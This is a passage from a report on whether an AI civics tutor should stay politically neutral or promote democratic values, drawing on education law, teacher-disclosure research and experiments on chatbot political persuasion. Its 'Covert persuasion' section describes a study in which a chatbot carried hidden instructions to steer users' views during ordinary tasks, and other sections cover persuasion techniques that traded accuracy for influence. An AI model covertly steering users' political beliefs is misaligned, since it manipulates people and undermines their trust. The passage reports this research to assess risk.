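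Wehling's report suggests a different difficulty. He wrote that educators had to agree only that the constitution was valid, and that they should accept rival interpretations of it and even attempts to change essential parts. His main example of a question they could disagree on was whether democracy is a form of government or a way of life. Engartner and Kenner treat it as a way of life that should extend to every area of society. The Christian Democratic education ministers of the 1970s rejected that idea in print. A teacher who stops racist abuse can therefore appeal to the constitution, but one who teaches that companies should be run democratically is taking a side in an old dispute between political parties.

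Wehling also did not say whether teachers should treat prejudice as one more controversial opinion or as something to combat. He could leave the question open because West Germany in 1976 had no strong extremist parties, and he noted that educators already shared an unspoken sense of what was politically acceptable. A school elsewhere could not assume the same agreement, so it would have to write down the values its AI tutor may defend.

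### Legal duties in England and the United States

England combines the two policies in law. The Education Act 1996 requires those who run state schools to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. When political issues come up, they must take reasonable steps to present opposing views to pupils in a balanced way. Since 2014 the government has also expected schools to promote what it calls fundamental British values: democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance.

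In 2007, Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, tested the duty of balance by suing the government for sending Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. The judge allowed teachers to show the film with guidance notes that pointed out where it departed from mainstream science. He took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, which does not require equal time for each side.

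The Act places these duties on local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers, so a school that gave pupils a partisan AI tutor would struggle to defend itself by arguing that no teacher had written the replies.

In the United States, most such rules come from the states. Torres (2026) reports in *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* that conservative legislatures in 18 states passed laws between 2021 and 2023 on how schools teach race, gender or American history. Some ban particular ideas. Tennessee's, for example, bars schools from teaching that a person's race makes them inherently racist. A 2025 executive order also threatens to withhold federal money from schools that practise "indoctrination".

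Texas shows how hard it is to legislate for balance. Its first law, which took effect in September 2021, required teachers who chose to discuss a controversial issue to explore it from "diverse and contending perspectives". The following month, an administrator in Southlake advised teachers who had a book about the Holocaust in their classrooms to also offer one with an opposing view. The district apologised. By then legislators had passed a replacement law, which took effect that December and requires teachers to explore such topics objectively and without political bias. The new wording no longer calls for contending perspectives, but teachers still have to guess what counts as bias.

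The Texas law also stops schools from giving course credit for lobbying officials. A German teacher following Wehling's last principle might have students write to their representative about a bus route, but a Texas teacher could not grade that letter. This difference would cause trouble for an AI tutor sold in both places.

Laws can also discourage teachers from raising subjects they are free to teach. Education Week cites a 2025 survey in which school district leaders described teachers as "tiptoeing" around potentially controversial topics. In 2024, almost a third of principals said the belief that civics is too political was an obstacle to teaching it in their schools.

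### Kelly's four stances and the dispute over disclosure

The German principles and these laws leave open whether a teacher may tell students what she thinks. In 1986 the education scholar Thomas Kelly described four stances a teacher can take on controversial issues, the last two of which differ in whether the teacher shares her own view.

| Stance | In a lesson on rent control | Main objection |
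|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | The teacher keeps the subject out of class | Students get no practice in discussing it |
| Exclusive partiality | The teacher argues for one answer and gives the others no fair hearing | Students cannot judge for themselves |
| Neutral impartiality | Students argue every side and the teacher keeps her view private | Students may guess her view, or think she has none |
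| Committed impartiality | Students argue every side and the teacher says what she thinks | Her authority may sway them |

Kelly favoured committed impartiality. He thought students should see an adult hold a political view openly, invite criticism of it and treat opponents fairly, which a teacher can't demonstrate if she always hides her opinion.

*Pre-service Teachers' Perspectives on the Role of Teachers* analysed what 50 trainee teachers in South Korea wrote about Kelly's stances. Most preferred either committed impartiality, in which teachers share their own views, or neutral impartiality, in which they withhold them. Supporters of committed impartiality saw the teacher as a role model or an equal participant in the discussion, and doubted that the teacher's opinion would influence students much. Supporters of neutral impartiality said that teachers are public officials with a duty of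 political neutrality, that students might accept their views uncritically, and that parents might complain.

In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy distinguishes sharing a view as one among many from advocating it. McAvoy imagines a teacher, Mr. Ford, whose class has studied gun rights for two weeks and is evenly split over a ban on assault rifles. When a student asks what he thinks, he declines to say and has someone from each side state the best argument for the other. McAvoy considers this reasonable, but Mr. Ford could also have said that he opposed the ban and was troubled that most Americans supported it. That might have led the class to discuss whether lawmakers should follow the majority. His students were unlikely to adopt his opinion just because he had stated it, since they had spent two weeks hearing every side.

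She worries more about views that teachers reveal without noticing, which she and Diana Hess call "political seepage". Her example is an economics teacher who says in a lecture that all the indicators improved under President Obama and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they're talking about. Whether they improved depends on the indicator and the comparison. Some students will take the remark as fact and others as propaganda. Nancy and Richard Niemi found in 2007 that teachers who made such remarks typically did not recall them and believed they kept their politics to themselves.

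Political conditions also affect the choice of whether to disclose political views. In *Teaching controversial issues when democracy is under attack*, Pace advises American teachers not to disclose theirs in the current climate unless they have a clear and compelling purpose and have thought about the consequences.

### The Hess and McAvoy study

The best-known evidence on teachers disclosing their political views comes from a study that Hess and McAvoy ran between 2005 and 2009 with 1,001 students and 35 teachers in 21 high schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They surveyed students before and after a social studies course, observed classes, interviewed teachers and some of the students, and later followed up with some of the students. They published the results in *The Political Classroom* (2015).

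Students were more comfortable than teachers with disclosure. Of 518 students surveyed, 79% agreed that it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions in class, though in interviews those who approved insisted that teachers should not push or preach. About half of the teachers worried that sharing a view would influence students. Students in classes that consisted mostly of lectures were more eager to hear the teacher's opinion than students in classes with a lot of discussion. McAvoy suspects that a provocative opinion makes a lecture more interesting but matters less when students are pursuing their own arguments.

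The philosopher Harry Brighouse (2015) picks out two other findings in a blog post named after the book, *The Political Classroom*. Students believed that a teacher's disclosure had no effect on their own views but did affect their classmates'. They can't all be right, because they are one another's classmates. Students in the same room also disagreed about whether their teacher disclosed at all, and tended to approve of whatever they thought the teacher did. Brighouse wrote the book's afterword and works with McAvoy, so he is not a detached reviewer, but these findings don't reflect well on the students or on teacher disclosure.

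The study therefore shows what students think of disclosure but not how it affects them. Nobody randomly assigned teachers to reveal or hide their views, and liking a teacher could explain both a student's approval and any change of mind. The teachers were not a random sample, and the fieldwork ended years before Donald Trump first ran for president as a Republican. More recent evidence on the mood in class is fairly reassuring. In a 2025 survey of high school students that Education Week cites, more than three-quarters said their teachers never or rarely made them uncomfortable about sharing a different opinion.

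### Whose disclosure the public objects to

Parents and voters judge teachers too, and Torres measured how consistently they do it. He works for Heterodox Academy, a nonprofit that promotes viewpoint diversity in education. In March 2025 he surveyed 537 adults, a random half of a national poll's sample, and weighted the answers to match the population.

Most respondents, 57%, said that public schools should not promote specific political views. Another 16% wanted schools to promote conservative views, 9% wanted liberal ones, and 18% did not care. When asked about local schools, 47% did not know whether the schools promoted either side's views, 37% thought they did, and 17% thought they did not.

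The question was about liberal and conservative views, so the 57% do not necessarily oppose teaching students to tolerate others or accept a fair defeat. The figure supports neutrality between parties, which both policies require.

Torres then ran an experiment in which each respondent read about a tenth-grade government teacher who told his class whom he had voted for in 2024. Respondents were randomly assigned a version that named Donald Trump, named Kamala Harris or didn't name the candidate. Across all respondents, the version made no difference to the average judgment of the teacher. But among people who identified with a party, 55% said the teacher was wrong when he had voted for the other party's candidate, compared with 35% when he had voted for their own party's.

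Partisans were slower to condemn a teacher who backed their own candidate, but their outright approval changed much less. About 27% found the disclosure acceptable when the teacher backed their candidate, and 21% did when he backed the opponent. Most of the extra disapproval in the second case came from people who would otherwise have said that they needed more information, a group that shrank from 38% to 24%.

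The result has weaknesses. Torres did not register his analysis in advance, and the experiment covered only one kind of behaviour. The pattern held when he grouped respondents by ideology instead of party, but disappeared when he grouped them by whether they liked Trump. Respondents may also have disagreed about how much a teacher's vote influences a class.

Still, a similar pattern appeared when people judged their own local schools. Among partisans who thought those schools promoted their own side's views, 71% approved, while 75% of those who thought the schools promoted the other side's views objected. These groups were small, at 66 and 83 people. Torres suggests that schools in liberal and conservative areas could diverge politically as a result, even though most people in both places say they want impartial teaching. A lack of complaints about a school's AI tutor is therefore weak evidence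 of balance, since a tutor that shared the town's political leaning might never attract any.

### Whether lessons make students more tolerant

A promotion policy is worth its drawbacks only if teaching can strengthen democratic commitments. The most encouraging classroom evidence on tolerance comes from a trial that Patricia Avery and colleagues published in 1992. American secondary students spent four weeks studying the psychology and history of intolerance and the role of dissent in a democracy, while comparison classes had their usual lessons. On average, students in the unit moved from mild intolerance to mild tolerance, and the gain was still there four weeks later, though a few students became less tolerant. The researchers did not assign students to the unit at random, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the gain. Four weeks is also a short follow-up for an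 attitude that is supposed to last into adult life.

In a stricter test, published in 2011, Donald Green and colleagues randomly assigned 59 high school classes with more than 1,000 students to either an enhanced course on constitutional rights or ordinary civics. The enhanced course clearly improved students' knowledge of rights but did not increase their support for civil liberties.

Avery's unit dealt with why people want to silence their opponents, while the course in Green's trial mainly explained what the Constitution protects. The difference in results may come from this difference in content or from the weaker design of the earlier study, and no trial has compared the two courses directly. But the later result is a warning to the makers of a tutor like CivicsMind that a student can learn the rule in Brandenburg v. Ohio perfectly and still want the city to ban a march by people she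 hates.

A larger randomized trial, reported by Dennis Barr and colleagues in 2015, gives some support to the optimists. It tested teacher training from Facing History and Ourselves, a nonprofit whose lessons use events such as the Holocaust to discuss moral choices. Compared with the control group, students of the trained teachers reported more tolerance of people with different views. However, Barr worked for the nonprofit. The students also described their own attitudes, so some may have repeated what the course taught them to say.

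Students' opinion of the teacher also seems to matter. In the 1970s Dennis Goldenson tested a short unit on civil liberties in Minnesota high schools and found that students were more likely to change their attitudes if they considered the teacher credible. Steven Finkel and Howard Ernst surveyed 600 South African students in 1998, four years after apartheid ended. Civics classes were associated with greater political knowledge, but with democratic values mainly where students thought highly of their teachers and the teachers used active methods such as role play. Because this was a survey, the explanation may instead be that students who already held democratic values liked their civics teachers more.

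Research on prejudice gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect, though reducing prejudice is a different task from increasing tolerance. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments in 2021 and found an average improvement of about 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are around the average). If scores on the 6-to-30 tolerance scale had a standard deviation of 5 points, a gain of that size would move a student from 11 to about 13. Larger studies tended to find smaller effects, and about three-quarters of the experiments tested brief interventions whose long-term effects remain unclear.

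### What carries over to an AI tutor

Wehling's principles apply to an AI tutor with little change. The ban on overwhelming students may matter more for a chatbot, which can keep producing arguments long after a teacher would have had to move on to the next student. McAvoy's idea of seepage also applies, but a school that keeps transcripts of a tutor's sessions can find the kind of slanted aside that a human teacher would have forgotten.

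Kelly's stances fit AI tutors less well. A tutor can easily practise neutral impartiality, but committed impartiality depends on an adult who has lived with a political view, votes on it and can explain what would change her mind. A chatbot that stated a preference for one candidate would be reporting a tendency left by its training, and might state a different one if the student reworded the question. Students would learn little from it about how a citizen holds an opinion. A tutor can still be open in a more limited way, by telling students who built it, which commitments it promotes and which political leanings researchers have found in the underlying model.

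The absence of classmates is a greater loss. Pace points out that a classroom is typically the only place where young people learn to discuss their views with peers from different backgrounds. She describes Margaret, a student teacher at a Catholic school in Northern Ireland, who had her pupils discuss who should qualify for compensation as a victim of the Troubles. Some had to argue the position of the Democratic Unionist Party, which has its roots in the Protestant community. They found that hard, and Margaret told them that they didn't have to believe the arguments but needed to understand them. An AI tutor could have supplied the same arguments, perhaps better ones, but a student arguing with a chatbot takes no social risk and doesn't have to share a classroom with an opponent afterward. It might make sense for the tutor to prepare each student for the discussion and leave the discussion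 itself to the class.

Margaret also knew her pupils, which let her judge what they would find difficult. Pace advises teachers to play devil's advocate when a class falls into groupthink, but to act as an ally when a lone student voices an important minority view. Suppose a student argues for stricter immigration rules. If all her classmates agree with her, she probably needs to hear objections. If they have been shouting her down, she may need help stating her case. A tutor that sees only this student can't easily tell which situation she is in, and will treat both alike unless a teacher tells it which one applies.

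Students and parents also know who the teacher is. A student can learn to discount the opinions of a teacher whose politics are obvious, and a parent can ask for a meeting. Goldenson's result suggests that credibility makes a teacher more persuasive, but evidence about trusted teachers doesn't show whether students will find a chatbot credible in the same way.

Researchers have only begun to ask teachers what they think of AI's role in teaching controversial issues. *Teacher Subjectivity Toward AI in Addressing Controversial Issues for Civic Education*, presented at a conference in April 2026, used Q methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers look for groups of people with similar rankings. It found consistent patterns in how social studies teachers view that role, including both challenges and possibilities. The method can identify the main outlooks in a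 profession but doesn't measure how many teachers hold each one. The study also records what teachers expect from AI, which may differ from what happens in their classes.

Scale also changes the problem. McAvoy considers a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton button to school in 2016. Her button is one message among many if her colleagues wear a variety of them, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school appears to have taken a side. An AI tutor used in thousands of schools is more like the second case, even if its bias is much subtler than a button. Letting each district adjust the tutor would restore some variety and local judgement, but it would also make it easier for schools to diverge in the way Torres describes, since a district could give its tutor a slant that local voters were happy to overlook.

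## How much a chatbot can change political beliefs

Hess and McAvoy's study could not show how much a teacher's stated opinion changes students' views. The effect of a chatbot is easier to measure, because researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots with different instructions and record the full conversations. They have run many such experiments since 2024, nearly all on adults. The results can help developers judge how much harm a hidden political lean might do in a neutral tutor, and whether a promotion policy would work.

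### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 language models to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. The average was 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed.

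Some chatbots were much more persuasive than others. Post-training, which means any training after a model has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most effective method used a second model to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn by how much each was likely to change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. This method made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points). Adapting the argument to the person's views and background added less than half a point on average.

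The most persuasive technique resembled a civics tutor's ordinary work of supplying relevant facts quickly. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A tutor could therefore sway students without emotional appeals, for example by giving eight good facts for one side of a minimum-wage debate and three for the other.

More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed an automated fact-check, but in the most persuasive set-ups nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model instructed to make information up became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims.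 A tutor that answers only from a vetted library might therefore make fewer errors and be just as persuasive, so a school that checks only the accuracy of its tutor's claims could miss a strong political lean.

Instructing a chatbot to be accurate helps when one side of an argument is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy also reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. A school could put the same instruction in its tutor's system prompt. This would give students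 some protection from a false story about stolen votes, but not from a one-sided case on an open question such as the voting age, because every sentence of that case can be true.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shift averaged ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people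 and also found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so a school's choice of model may affect how much a slanted tutor would influence students.

By June 2026, AI systems were beating expert human persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched them against professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, who were offered cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems reliably won, by about 5 points according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Coached experts could tie with an AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and length. The lead is recent, since *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies and found no overall difference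 in persuasiveness between models and people.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The experiments covered matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and a language model wrote all the replies in both cases. If students treat a tutor the same way, they will get less practice in arguing than they would with a classmate. A tutor that asked for their strongest objection before going on might give them more practice and also limit its own influence.

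### Covert persuasion

These experiments measure the effect of arguing about politics with a chatbot. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies. One possible reason is that people rarely talk politics with chatbots unless asked to. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

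Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each participant in one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

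The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and conversations about jobs or money can easily lead to it. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and when the subject still came up too rarely, they added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it.

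On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument raised the share of participants on the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation raised it by 21. These figures count people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg's points, which measure movement along a scale. The data were reasonably consistent with a covert effect anywhere from –1.6 to 3.7 points (the 95% confidence interval), so the effect on this question may have been zero. A more sensitive scale that combined three questions showed a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

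The rarity of the covert arguments only partly explains their weak effect. When the researchers adjusted for participants who never received one, the covert effect doubled to 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants in the covert group also seem to have sensed something, because they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend.

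### What a slight lean in a tutor could do

If a tutor with a slight lean had this covert effect of one percentage point on a million students, about 10,000 more of them would support the favoured policy. The confidence interval ranges from 16,000 fewer supporters to 37,000 more. The open conversation's effect of 21 points would mean 210,000 more supporters.

A shift of one percentage point is about a third of a student in a class of 30, too little for a teacher to notice, but it could matter in an election. Among a million students, it would be 10,000 people. If 10,000 voters switched sides, the margin would change by 20,000 votes, more than Joe Biden's lead of about 12,000 in Georgia in 2020. However, a tutor's million students would be spread over many states, and most would be too young to vote.

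A tutor with a political leaning would also differ from the chatbot in this experiment, mostly in ways that would increase its influence. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, whereas politics is the subject a civics tutor teaches. Adults who find a chatbot biased can switch to another one, but students can't if their school requires them to use a particular tutor.

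A chatbot's effect on overall opinion also depends on which side it argues. Velez's chatbot argued against each participant's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, and the changes would partly cancel out in the overall level of support. A tutor that leaned towards one side would push every student the same way, although students who already agreed would have less room to move.

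A side experiment in the same study more closely resembles a lesson. Before the main treatment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account made people's attitudes more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If attitudes follow a bell curve and students start out evenly divided, a shift of 0.168 would move about 7% of them from a negative to a positive view. A slight lean might shift far fewer students, because this chatbot was explicitly instructed to be positive and social media is not a party issue.

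A chatbot can lean politically through emphasis alone, even when its facts are accurate. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 American adults discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but two framed them with values that favoured either cutting or raising the budget. Participants' preferences moved in the direction of the frame. Some people became more committed to their original preference when the frame clashed with their politics, including a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts. The study covered one issue and lost 178 of its 514 recruits, so it is better evidence that framing can change preferences than of how much it changes them.

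Wise and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions, even against their own party, and recognising the bias did little to protect them. A school therefore has more reason to worry about bias in how its tutor explains an assigned topic than about a stray remark in a lesson on something else. It also can't rely on students to resist the bias by noticing it.

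### Prebunking election rumours

A promotion policy would deliberately use a chatbot's influence to strengthen commitments such as electoral integrity. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of whether this works. The study used prebunking, which means explaining why a false claim is wrong before a person encounters it in full. The method comes from inoculation theory, which compares a weakened dose of misinformation to a vaccine.

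The experiment began with 5,432 registered US voters, who took part between 24 October and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election. The researchers assigned each voter to one topic, either the claim that votes by non-citizens could decide elections in Arizona and Nevada or the claim that voter rolls were full of dead people and of voters supposedly more than 150 years old.

Participants in the treatment group then received prebunking on their topic, either as an article or in a chat with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had also written the articles, using a prompt that the researchers had refined with expert reviewers. In the chat, it followed a script in which it went through the two rumours, explained the problems with each, and invited questions.

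The comparison group got an active placebo, which was AI-written material in the same formats about making a plan to vote and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Any difference between the groups should come from the prebunking rather than just from spending time with an AI on the subject of voting. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims, and rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with the rumours and how confident they were that votes across the country would be counted accurately. The researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again about a week after the election.

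Prebunking initially lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points, and the effect was 0.20 points at the second survey. It also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points at first, but the difference after the election was 0.08 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Group | Rumour belief before | Effect at once | Effect after the election | Election confidence before | Effect at once | Effect after the election |
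|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 | –0.32 | –0.20 | 7.0 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.5 | –0.29 | –0.07 | 8.4 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Independents | 4.4 | –0.30 | –0.35 | 6.8 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Republicans | 7.0 | –0.31 | –0.19 | 5.8 | +0.25 | +0.06 |

Prebunking's immediate effect on rumour belief was almost the same in every party, which is encouraging for a tutor that has to correct false claims in a politically mixed class. The later estimates for each party are less certain, and only the one for independents is statistically clear. The effects are also small. Before the experiment, Republicans believed the rumours about 4.5 points more than Democrats did, so a drop of 0.3 points is about a fifteenth of that gap. But the rumour articles alone raised belief by about 0.19 points in the placebo group, and prebunking more than reversed that rise.

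Belief in the rumours that participants had not discussed also fell, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 points after the election. People who learned why non-citizen voting is rare, for example, also became more doubtful of claims about dead voters. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation. But all the rumours in the study were false, so the results can't show whether participants became better at judging claims or more reluctant to believe any claim of fraud, even a well-supported one.

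Donald Trump's victory between the two surveys probably explains why the effect on election confidence faded. People trust an election more after their side wins and less after it loses, which political scientists call the winner effect. Compared with other people who had given the same answers before the election, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point, six times the initial effect of prebunking. A change that large would make a remaining effect of a tenth of a point hard to detect.

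A commitment to accepting fair defeat is supposed to overcome the winner effect, since someone who trusts elections only when her side wins lacks that commitment. The most relevant figure in the table is therefore for Democrats after they lost. Those who received prebunking were 0.09 points more confident than those who did not, with a standard error of 0.12, so the experiment gives no good evidence that prebunking helped the losing side accept the result.

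Linegar and colleagues did not test support for the norm that losers should concede. The outcomes they list also don't include party or candidate preference, so the study doesn't show whether the lesson changed those preferences.

The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article, but the two performed about equally well on rumour belief. The article group had only 624 participants, too few to rule out a small difference. The chatbot had larger estimated effects on election confidence.

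Results from other experiments differ on how much conversation adds. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly better than a generic one. Linegar's chatbot had to stay close to the content of the articles, which may be why it added so little. For a well-known rumour, a school might do nearly as well with a page of text that every parent can read in advance.

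Prebunking works by weakening a false belief, and strengthening a belief may be harder. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations in which an AI argued for or against participants' views on housing, immigration and economic policy. Arguing against a view reduced people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, but arguing for it didn't increase their confidence. If democratic norms work the same way, a tutor could more easily make intolerant students less sure of their views than make somewhat tolerant students more tolerant.

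### Chatbots that reduce polarization

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a chatbot instructed to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine. In an experiment with 811 adults, polarization was about 20 percentage points lower among people who talked to this chatbot than among those who talked to a control chatbot, and an effect was still detectable a month later. However, the control chatbot had instructions to leave people more confident in their existing views, so part of the difference may come from the control group becoming more extreme. In a second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot, paid human persuaders and a plain list of the same arguments all reduced polarization by roughly 10 points.

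A civics tutor should not adopt this goal under either policy, because the midpoint of Walter's Ukraine scale, keeping support at its current level, is itself a political position.

Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* reports two experiments in which chatbots argued against the most polarized views of 1,035 American adults. Both blunt and receptive chatbots made those views less extreme. But participants felt warmer towards human opponents, and more aware of the limits of their own knowledge, after talking to the receptive chatbots, which acknowledged their points and asked questions. Hruschka and Appel apply their findings only to positions within democratic debate, and say that reducing polarization is not a reasonable goal when one side's views are racist or sexist. A tutor could use the receptive style while presenting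 both sides of an issue, but the experiments did not test that.

Partisan hostility can also fall with little change in people's policy views. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, assigned 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to chatbots that spoke as members of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them. When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with participants, the gap in their warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 11%, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other side. Their own positions barely changed.

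This result suits a promotion policy, because the method improves feelings between opponents without changing their policy views. But nearly all of the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. A tutor that used the method would also have to play a partisan, and should tell students that it was doing so.

Warmer feelings differ from tolerance and may not change how people treat their opponents. In Walter's immigration experiment, none of the three treatments significantly changed how much money participants were willing to give to someone who disagreed with them.

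### Tutors that students see as partisan

People currently seem fairly open to political messages from AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing view, and less hostile to the other side, when they believed an AI had written the message. That openness may depend on people not seeing AI as partisan.

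*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people are less persuaded by a chatbot they see as politically biased. The 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

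Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the persuasive effect was 28% smaller (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans. It had a larger effect than a general statement that AI can be biased and that developers try to correct it, which suggests that people were reacting specifically to a bias against their own side.

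A tutor that students see as partisan would be least effective with the students it most needs to reach. Suppose a prebunking lesson lowers belief in a rumour by 0.32 points among students who trust the tutor, and the effect is 28% smaller among those who think it favours the other party. Belief in the second group would fall by only about 0.23 points. The two figures come from different studies, so this is only an illustration. The problem would affect a neutral tutor too, since it also has to correct false claims. A tutor seen as left-wing would correct conservative students less effectively than liberal ones, even if it gave them identical lessons.

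Almost three-quarters of the effect remained even after the strongest warning, so a tutor with a partisan reputation could still teach students something. People who were warned also wrote more and argued more, which a civics teacher might welcome. Students' suspicion would be less of a problem for a school that mainly wants them to practise judgement than for one that mainly wants them to reach the right answer.

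The finding also complicates the advice to tell students about a model's known leanings. Telling them is fair and may make them more careful, but the warnings in this experiment weakened arguments that ChatGPT was instructed to keep truthful. A tutor could reduce this effect by being specific. For example, it could say that researchers have found a lean in the underlying model's answers on tax policy, then show the recount report that supports its claims about an election. Hiding a lean is also risky, because Velez's participants rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased even though they had received no warning.

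### What is missing on students

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short studies of adults. Most participants were online volunteers who received a small payment for one conversation, and the longest experiment, by Velez and colleagues, lasted only eight weeks after the practice period. There seems to be no published randomised trial of how a chatbot affects adolescents' political beliefs, or of a civics course that uses an AI tutor. The closest study is a 2025 paper by Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi on chatbots that give voting advice. According to its title, these chatbots "inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters". Its participants were of voting age, and they used a tool for choosing between candidates rather than taking a course.

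Students may be easier to influence than the adults in these experiments. Many have not yet formed firm opinions, and Velez and colleagues expected basic income to be an easy test because people lacked firm opinions about it. A tutor also has the school's authority behind it and can return to a subject week after week. On the other hand, the adults were paid for their attention, while a student rushing through homework may skim. Students also hear replies to a tutor's arguments from parents, teachers and classmates. The constitutional rights course did not increase support for civil liberties, which is another reason for caution.

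The effect of repetition is just as uncertain. Velez's weekly surveys showed no sign that covert persuasion built up over time, but the persuasion consisted of brief mentions that many participants never saw. A term of lessons on tolerance would expose students to much more persuasion. The effects might accumulate, or they might fade between lessons as those of single conversations do. Some students might also start to resist once they worked out what beliefs the tutor was promoting.

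## Cases where neutrality and democratic commitments conflict

A policy of political neutrality and a policy of promoting democratic commitments should lead an AI tutor to give much the same answer when a student asks how a bill becomes law. The answers diverge when a question involves a democratic commitment that someone in politics disputes.

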